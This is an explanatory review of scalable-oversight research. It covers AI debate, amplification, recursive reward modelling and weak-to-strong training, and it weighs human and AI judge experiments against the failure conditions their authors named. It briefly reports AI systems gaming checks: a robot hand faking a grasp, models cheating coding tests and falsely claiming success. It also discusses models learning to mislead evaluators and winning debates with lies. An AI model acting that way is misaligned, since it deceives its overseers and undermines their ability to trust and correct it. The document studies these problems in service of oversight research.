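# How proponents of scalable oversight said it could fail, and what later tests found

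## Three oversight methods and how their authors said they could fail

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed its best-known methods between 2018 and 2023. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the system in training. Recursive reward modelling is a variant of amplification. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. When these methods were proposed, AI systems were still mostly weaker than the people supervising them, so nobody could test the methods on systems more capable than their supervisors. The researchers wrote down what might make the methods fail, and later experiments and proofs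 bear on many of those statements.

### Where human feedback runs out

Developers commonly steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so nobody has to define good behaviour in advance. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took a person less than an hour. It also describes a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

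That repair was possible because someone noticed the trick. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes a harder case, in which a model writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code that even experts would struggle to understand. Evaluators could still approve or reject the code, but the model would be trained to win their approval whether or not the code was correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that the errors left after such training will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, because training tends to remove only the errors they spot. Current models already make many errors on hard tasks, though many of these are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time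 and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

It is less certain how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that after RLHF, human approval of a model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious bugs in the study's code. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, and the model being trained saw so little of it that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. After they fixed both bugs in one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat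 the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the evidence for how far standard training leads models to act on it.

Giving the evaluator an AI assistant helps only if the assistant makes errors easier to see. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that if people repeat the assistant's mistakes, their feedback may keep rewarding wrong or unsafe behaviour. Debate is a form of assistance meant to ensure that someone always has a reason to point out errors.

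### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game as follows:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

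Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers even to questions that the judge could not have answered alone. They said that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

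Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped early might choose the wrong answer, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

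The full case for choosing Bali or Alaska is a tree of arguments, replies and replies to those replies that is far too big to read. The debate follows only one path through it. That path can stand for the whole tree because each debater picks the strongest move available at each turn, so if Bob had a better objection on another branch, he would have used it. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score. But if neither debater is skilled enough to find the decisive objection, the judge can't learn anything from its absence.

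Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, as an analogy for what debate could achieve. In their analogy, the judge is a simple program that can do only a modest amount of checking. If two perfect debaters argue before it for enough turns, the program can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For example, the debaters might be asked how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The theorem assumes perfect play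 and a judge who applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels, picked at random. On its own it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player claimed the true digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. They took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge chose whichever claimed digit better fitted those six pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and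 85.2%.

The choice of pixels improved between the two conditions, while the judge's ability and the number of pixels it saw stayed the same. Making the liar commit to a digit first also mattered a good deal. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest player's share in the six-pixel game fell to 74.4%. The set-up favoured honesty in one respect, because a player could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, whereas a debater arguing in words can make things up. The players were also search programs that could try out moves on the judge before making them, not trained debaters. Their advantage was that they saw more than the judge, which Irving and colleagues used as a stand-in for reasoning better. Many later experiments with text kept this information gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Results from debate experiments since then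 have been mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to answer hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A person splits the choice into smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer these questions, and the person combines the answers, deciding how to weigh cost against usefulness. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Its copies can now answer slightly harder questions, which lets the person and the copies together tackle harder ones in the next round. At the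 start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of that person. Christiano and colleagues showed that a model can learn to solve five toy problems this way, such as finding the shortest path through a network. However, a hand-written program split up the problems, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions.

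In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to evaluating outputs and called it recursive reward modelling. One of their examples is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and judging every draft would take a very long time, so helper systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the evaluator uses their work to score the novel. The helpers have already been trained with human feedback on these tasks, which are simpler than writing a novel. In general, the system from one round helps people evaluate the system in the next. The list of things to check has to be complete. If no helper looks at the pacing, for example, the novel-writing system may do anything with it. Leike and colleagues also left open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow from round to round.

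### Weak-to-strong training

Debate and amplification try to improve the supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead studied how well a strong model could learn from weak supervision. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. The student might simply learn to copy the small model's mistakes. The hope is that it already understands the task well from its earlier training on large amounts of text, so the labels need only indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues reserved the term scalable oversight for methods that improve the supervision itself. Later usage is often broader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, discusses weak-to-strong supervision as scalable oversight, alongside amplification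 and debate.

To measure success they also trained the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what it can do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. Students beat their supervisors in nearly all of the 2023 experiments, by margins that varied widely with the task. Researchers need true labels to compute the PGR, so they can compute it only for tasks that somebody can already grade. Such labels may not exist for the superhuman systems the method is ultimately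 meant for.

### Falsifiers, assumptions and disanalogies

A failure condition is something a method's proponents said in advance would make it fail or stop it from scaling. These conditions come in three forms, and evidence bears on each differently.

Irving and colleagues gave a falsifier for debate, meaning an observation that would show the method has failed. By the last statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, "the model is not working". Anyone running a debate can check this by asking the judge's opinion after different statements.

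Amplification assumes that a person with several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this is a modest demand, since ten copies that together do only 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. But the assumption can fail unnoticed, because on a question that nobody can grade, people can't tell when the combined answer is worse than a single copy's.

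A disanalogy is a difference between today's experiment and the future case that could make a good result misleading. Burns and colleagues named imitation as one. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily reproduce human errors. The strong models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting weaker models, which is a reason to doubt the experiments' successes but does not excuse their failures.

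Most of the failure conditions in the founding papers read as worries. Irving and colleagues listed ten under the title "Reasons to worry", and five of the ten headings are questions, several of them about whether human judges are good enough. Only the passage on swinging judges states what result would mean that debate is not working, and it does not say how many statements are too many. Leike and colleagues named five challenges, including reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the reward) and the amount of feedback required, and said that each could prevent reward modelling from scaling. They added that success was not guaranteed, but did not say what finding would lead them to give the method up. Burns and colleagues came closer to naming such a finding when they wrote that if their findings were never useful with current models, this would be evidence of being on the wrong track, but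 they set no date for judging this.

This was reasonable, since these were research proposals and in 2018 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. The drawback is that a bad result seldom settles whether a method works. If judges do poorly, a proponent can suggest better instructions, more practice or a majority vote among several judges, all of which Irving and colleagues had already listed as possible remedies.

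Some worries have grown stronger without a decisive experiment. In 2018, Irving and colleagues doubted whether debate could combine several lines of evidence when they can't simply be added up. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, concluded that existing protocols are not suitable for judging whether a whole body of research shows an AI system to be safe. For example, ten papers may each point to safety but all rely on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave. Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal how much this shared reliance weakens their combined evidence.

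## Whether judges can be corrected by debate

Debate is useful only if judges who start out wrong or undecided usually end up right. Irving and colleagues gave several reasons this might not happen, including belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe, regardless of its logic. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already accepts. Bob may have a sound rebuttal, but it may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't, and a single debate may be too short for him to establish them. Irving and colleagues expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to increase and would make things worse otherwise.

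Judges might also be unable to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater has to say where the first mistake is, and the other defends that step until their disagreement narrows to a single inference. A judge can sometimes check such an inference without understanding its terms. If every A is the B of a C, there is only one C, and each C has only one B, then there is only one A, whatever the letters stand for. But Irving and colleagues did not know whether people would check inferences this way reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. A debate might also run to a hundred statements when the judge can follow only three at a time.

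Irving and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for the difficulty of combining several lines of evidence, in which one debater summarises the evidence and the other may attack any part of the summary. But some arguments depend on methods the judge has never learned. Someone who knows nothing about probability can't assess a statistical argument until a debater has convinced them that the statistics are sound, and advanced AI systems might rely on methods that no person knows.

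Another worry was that debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, which Irving and colleagues admitted sounds similar to training for deception. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. But nobody could define honesty for this purpose in advance, so the debaters could earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies. Competition at least gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies.

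Most of these worries are hard to test. The exception is the falsifier described in the previous section, a judge who still changes their mind after each new statement at the end of a debate.

### Honest ignorance and successful lies

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to answer every question. "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," they wrote. If the judge can see that a question is still open, people can leave it alone or look for more evidence. If a lie succeeds, the judge doesn't know that anything is wrong, and training rewards the debater who lied.

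They therefore wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided the debater could show why the question couldn't be settled. On the vacation question, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If debaters did not have to justify their ignorance, they could claim it every time. Researchers would notice if this happened so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice a debater claiming to know something that nobody in the debate could establish.

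AI systems could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying human judges by having people debate each other. The experiments would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. They guessed that debate would make good judges better but reinforce the biases of judges below some threshold of ability. They did not know whether people are above that threshold, and warned that the answer might vary widely from question to question. They also wanted to know whether researchers could identify good judges without knowing the right answers, whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it.

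A useful experiment needed a question with a known answer, a plausible false alternative, a judge who knew less than the debaters, and debaters who could lie well. Irving and Askell worried most that experiments would make debate look better than it is, since an honest person might beat a clumsy human liar but lose to a well-trained AI system. They also thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI systems advance.

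A few informal debates had already taken place at OpenAI. In one, about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater.

### The first experiments with text

The first formal experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and pick short supporting quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. In different rounds they had the story alone, with the quotations, or with both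 the quotations and the arguments.

Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. On the questions with the most tempting false answers, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The ranking was the same on the other questions. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have failed because the two writers worked separately and did not respond to each other. Nearly a quarter of the workers who took a follow-up survey said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

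The same group then added rebuttals, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers replied to the existing arguments, and 16 judges, the better half of a larger pool, had up to five minutes for each decision. With the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also read the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The new scoring reduced wrong answers to between 13% and 14%, whether or not judges read the arguments and rebuttals.

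Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate does not help with reading comprehension, though they thought it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with questions from the same collection. Their judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted from the story. The website highlighted exact quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented ones. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team, which partly met the need for people who can argue a false case well. Judges could ask questions. After each round they gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, with each extra round slightly lowering their score.

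The baseline was consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate brought no measurable gain. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges rated it worse than people at engaging with its opponent's arguments.

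Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why their human debates worked when the earlier ones had not. Their debaters had to be ready to defend every claim for as long as the judge had doubts, whereas the earlier format stopped after one rebuttal. Their judges could also ask for clarification. And because the judges couldn't skim the story, they had to rely on the debaters. This makes the experiment more like supervising a system that knows far more than its supervisor. But it also means judges start out close to guessing, so almost any genuine evidence will help them.

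Judges still made confident mistakes after watching debates. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were wrong 12% of the time. These mistakes are the cases closest to the successful lies that Irving and colleagues feared. Only the judges could express doubt, because the researchers had assigned each debater an answer to defend, and no debater could win by arguing that the question was unanswerable.

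A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AI models clearly improved judges' accuracy. They again hid the story from the judges and marked verified quotations. Debates lasted three rounds. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges were right.

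| Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much of the accuracy lost by hiding the story from the judge. Khan and colleagues called the results encouraging, but noted that future models may surpass their supervisors in more than knowledge.

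### How much of the gain comes from the quotations

These successes may be due more to the quotations than to the arguments. Verified quotations give the judge evidence that neither debater can fake, and in the first Parrish experiment they were the only thing that helped. Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who see only the question can't separate the two effects, because a debate supplies both quotations and arguments.

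The comparison with consultancy is more informative. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted an average of 5.8% of the story per session, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. So the amount of quoted text can't explain debate's advantage. Which passages the judge sees seems to matter more. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

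So competition does help, but here it helps by making debaters search for the right passage. A future AI system might be ahead of its judge because it reasons better, and then there may be no passage to find. Michael and colleagues made a similar point about knowledge built up from many examples, such as an expert's intuition, which may not reduce to a few claims that a judge can check. Debaters in their study could also settle the questions by revealing a small part of a story, so the worries about unfamiliar concepts and about weighing many pieces of evidence remain largely untested. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, but said that harder questions might produce them.

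Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges and included tasks in which no text was hidden from the judge. As Carro and colleagues summarize the findings in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did better than consultancy, but on tasks with no hidden text it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. It could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when judge and debaters were the same model. Kenton and colleagues also argued that hidden texts and verified quotations limit how far an experiment can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. One of their explanations for the weak results was that developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

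How much debate seems to help depends heavily on the baseline. Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is harder to beat when the judge already knows something about the subject. This is also the more practical comparison, because a debate is useful only if it leaves the judge better off. A judge who can't see the story can do little more than guess alone, so in that setting debate easily beats both baselines.

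*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also tested debate without an information gap between debaters and judge. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage, debate brought no gain. This limitation matters less for scalable oversight, which is meant for systems that do know better than their judges. But it means that experiments with evenly matched models provide little evidence about whether debate would work with such systems.

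### Judges who already hold a view

The hidden-story experiments could not test belief bias, because nobody has prior beliefs about a story they have never read. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge started with a probability between 45% and 55%.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people have opinions. They grouped human and AI judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical views. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy, and human judges benefited from it. AI judges were more accurate than human judges, and those told to adopt a human persona were the most accurate. However, participants judged more than one debate, so earlier debates could have influenced later verdicts.

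Carro and colleagues avoided this in October 2026 by showing each person a single debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement about each. About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. There was no hidden text, and participants had agreed not to look anything up. The researchers collected 507 human judgments, including 92 from the main debate condition and 80 from consultancy.

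Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The published percentages also show how many people changed their minds in each direction:

| | Right at first | Of these, switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at first | Of these, switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 | 4 | 54 | 19 |
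| Consultancy | 41 | 18 | 39 | 16 |

Debate corrected only 35% of the judges who started out wrong, about as often as consultancy, which corrected 41%. But consultants also talked 44% of the initially correct judges out of the right answer, compared with 11% in debate. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from protecting judges who were already right. Among people with a mistaken general belief, debate raised accuracy substantially, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but this was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

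The result is promising but small. A final score of 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. But only four of the 38 judges who started out right switched, whereas about half would have if debate had merely confused judges into guessing again.

This is better evidence than the hidden-story experiments gave that debate can help when the judge has no verified quotations. The debaters still knew many facts that the judges did not. In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge who had forgotten Concorde might well recognise it, and then find it hard to believe the opponent's claim that supersonic aircraft were never reliable. On many questions that people will want to ask advanced AI systems, debaters will have no equally familiar fact to appeal to.

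Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as a remedy for weak judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Confidence was a rough guide to accuracy after a debate, as judges whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. After consultancy, in which judges heard from a single adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 but accuracy did not improve.

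Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Among models that had not been told what to believe, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggested that debate helps most when judges learn something new from it, and these models probably knew many of the answers from their training. That could explain why strong judges gained little, but not why Gemma did so much worse.

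The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold mistaken beliefs. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction, so these figures are weak evidence about belief bias.

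Carro and colleagues concluded that debate is a viable path towards human oversight but cautioned against assuming that AI judges can replace people. Their caution matters for cost as well as safety, because Irving and colleagues expected that models trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates.

### Whether more persuasive debaters help or hurt

If training makes debaters more convincing, they could either inform judges better or fool them more easily. Khan and colleagues tested this by having 20 versions of four AI models debate each other over the hidden stories. They rated each version by how often it won, as in chess, and averaged over both sides of each question so that no version benefited from being assigned the easier answer. Every version was more persuasive when defending the right answer, and the more persuasive versions had a larger advantage. In debates between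 equally persuasive versions, judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, and consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. This difference between debate and consultancy supports Irving and colleagues' reply to the worry about deception, which was that having an opponent keeps persuasive debaters honest.

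Michael and colleagues saw a similar trend when they compared GPT-4 with human debaters, who argued better. Judges were more accurate with humans than with GPT-4 in debates (84% against 78%) and less accurate in consultancies (74% against 80%), although neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. When consultants argued for a wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time, while humans fooled them 40% of the time.

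More recent models lie better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people in conversation, with no opponent present. When people were unsure of the answer, models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. They were less persuasive arguing for falsehoods only when people were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when AI models did the persuading than when people did, and the researchers suggested that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, so they don't contradict Khan and colleagues. But they do suggest that judges can't rely on the truth being easier to argue for, and that they need an opponent who can find the lie and explain it.

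The evidence on persuasive debaters also comes from fairly weak optimisation. Khan and colleagues mainly picked the best of up to 16 arguments from models that had not been trained to win debates. Michael and colleagues warned that dishonest debaters may have winning strategies that their participants never found and that only much stronger optimisation would reveal. Training debaters by reinforcement learning applies this stronger kind of optimisation, and a later section covers the results.

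### Whether debates settle

The result that would falsify the claim would appear during a debate, so measuring final accuracy is not enough to test for it. Researchers need to ask for the judge's opinion after each round and check whether changes of mind become rarer.

The second experiment by Parrish and colleagues recorded judges' opinions twice, before and after the rebuttals. With ordinary scoring, the share of right answers barely changed, from 72.8% to 72.2%. Few judges may have changed their minds, or about as many may have switched to the right answer as away from it. Two readings are also too few to show whether a third round would have changed judges' opinions less than the second.

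Michael and colleagues collected more suitable data because their judges gave probabilities after every round, but they used these mainly to check whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy. They also examined last-minute swings, in which the judge changed sides and ended the debate before either debater could respond. These occurred in 8% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, or about two debates. In another 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues proposed making judges wait at least one more round after changing their minds. The figures cover only wrong verdicts, so they leave out judges who swung at the last moment and happened to be right. Judges also lost points for continuing, so some may have stopped while they could still have been persuaded.

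Comparing debates of different lengths gives indirect evidence about whether debate can correct judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges were about equally accurate after one turn and after two, with debaters trained separately for each length. If later arguments were swaying judges at random, accuracy should have dropped. But the lack of improvement is also disappointing, because debate relies on rebuttals to expose lies hidden in opening statements.

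None of this suggests that judges would keep changing their minds indefinitely, but the debates were too short to show it. The human debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and those in the studies by Khan and Carro stopped after three. The proof debate that Irving and colleagues imagined might need a hundred statements.

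## Whether hard questions can be broken into easier ones

Amplification requires more of people than debate, where they only have to judge. Someone who can't answer a question must still be able to split it into easier parts and then combine the answers. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 papers on both methods, gave an example in *Capability amplification* (2016). A model can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can then conclude that sugar is more than five times as soluble.

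Christiano and colleagues said the key assumption of their method, amplification, was that hard questions can be broken into easier ones. They defended it by pointing to human organisations, which often achieve far more than any one member could. They expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, since the copies have no conflicting interests and one can wait until another has finished. But members of an organisation usually know what the whole project is for and may have years to learn their part. Experiments on amplification usually give each helper a small piece of the work and very little time, an approach researchers call factored cognition.

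### Obstructions

Christiano calls something that would block amplification an obstruction. It is a way of dividing all possible question-answering systems into a weaker group and a stronger group so that nobody can combine copies of a system from the weaker group into something as good as a system from the stronger group. Further rounds of amplification don't help, because each round starts and ends in the weaker group.

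Christiano illustrated this with an artificial case. Suppose his brain stores a random yes or no for every possible string of zeros and ones, and the only way to look one up is to read him the string at one digit per second. If the procedure lasts an hour, nobody can find out the answer for a string longer than 3,600 digits, however many copies of him take part. Human values might be a realistic example, since working out what someone values could take longer than the time available with them. Christiano did not think this would matter much, because a system with a basic grasp of what people want could remain under human control and learn the rest later.

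He was more concerned about ideas that are slightly too complicated for any one helper. Suppose a large group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member has never seen calculus and works for only one day. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so no member will understand it. The group would have to spread the understanding across many members and still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. "This sounds like a hard problem," he wrote. It is also unclear which of them would notice if a chapter were wrong.

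### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Irving and colleagues described another limit when they compared amplification with debate. In the basic form of amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions that would expose a false answer. Suppose the model recommends Bali for a vacation, and the person asks about the weather, the beaches and the prices. Every reply may be true and favour Bali. But if the person never asks whether their passport will arrive in time, they won't discover the mistake. In a debate, the opposing model may know far more than the person and has a reason to mention the passport.

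The problem is worst when there are many things to ask about. Amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to find the best of a thousand destinations. In a debate, one side names a destination and the other names a better one if it can, so the judge compares only those two.

Irving and colleagues suggested training a second model to find subquestions that reveal inconsistencies in the first model's answers. The method would then no longer depend on what a person thinks to ask, but it would be much closer to debate, and it would still need a person who can recognise an inconsistency.

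### Universality

Some kinds of reasoning might be beyond any team of people, however large, even with good subquestions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People could either approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything they don't understand and permanently give up much of what AI could do.

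His essay *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define what a team would need in order to avoid this choice. Roughly, the team has to know everything useful that the AI system knows. Let E₁ be the team's beliefs, E₂ the beliefs that someone could reasonably read into the AI system's behaviour, and E the beliefs of an outside observer. The team's beliefs dominate the system's if, for any quantity X and any reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

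E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This means an observer who hears both opinions always goes with the team's. If the team puts the chance of rain at 30% and the AI system puts it at 70%, the observer settles on 30%, because they expect the team to have already taken account of whatever the system knows. The method is universal if this holds for every system, provided the team can use somewhat more computation than the system does. Observers would then have no reason to expect the system to trick the team. For example, if the system designed a computer with a hidden backdoor that would work, the team would know about it.

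Christiano thought a team could probably keep up with a program that draws conclusions from stated premises, because people can follow the steps and check whether the premises explain its past successes. A program that predicts events by simulating every atom in a room is harder to keep up with, because the team has to work out from the atoms what the people in the room are doing. He worried most about programs that "just work", such as one that forecasts the stock market well by a method nobody understands. The team can see that the forecasts are good, but it may not be able to tell what else the program has learned about the world. This case is difficult for amplification because modern neural networks come from a search for whatever predicts well. Christiano doubted that any version of amplification or debate he considered would be universal without further mechanisms.

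No experiment has come close to testing universality. Researchers have tested only the simpler question of whether splitting a problem helps at all.

### Splitting by a fixed rule

The toy problems in the 2018 amplification paper tested the training process. One was to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. To find the position after 40 shuffles, for example, a hand-written program asked the model for the position after 20, and then where an item starting from there would be after another 20. The program could look up the result of a single shuffle, so the model always had correct one-shuffle answers to build on.

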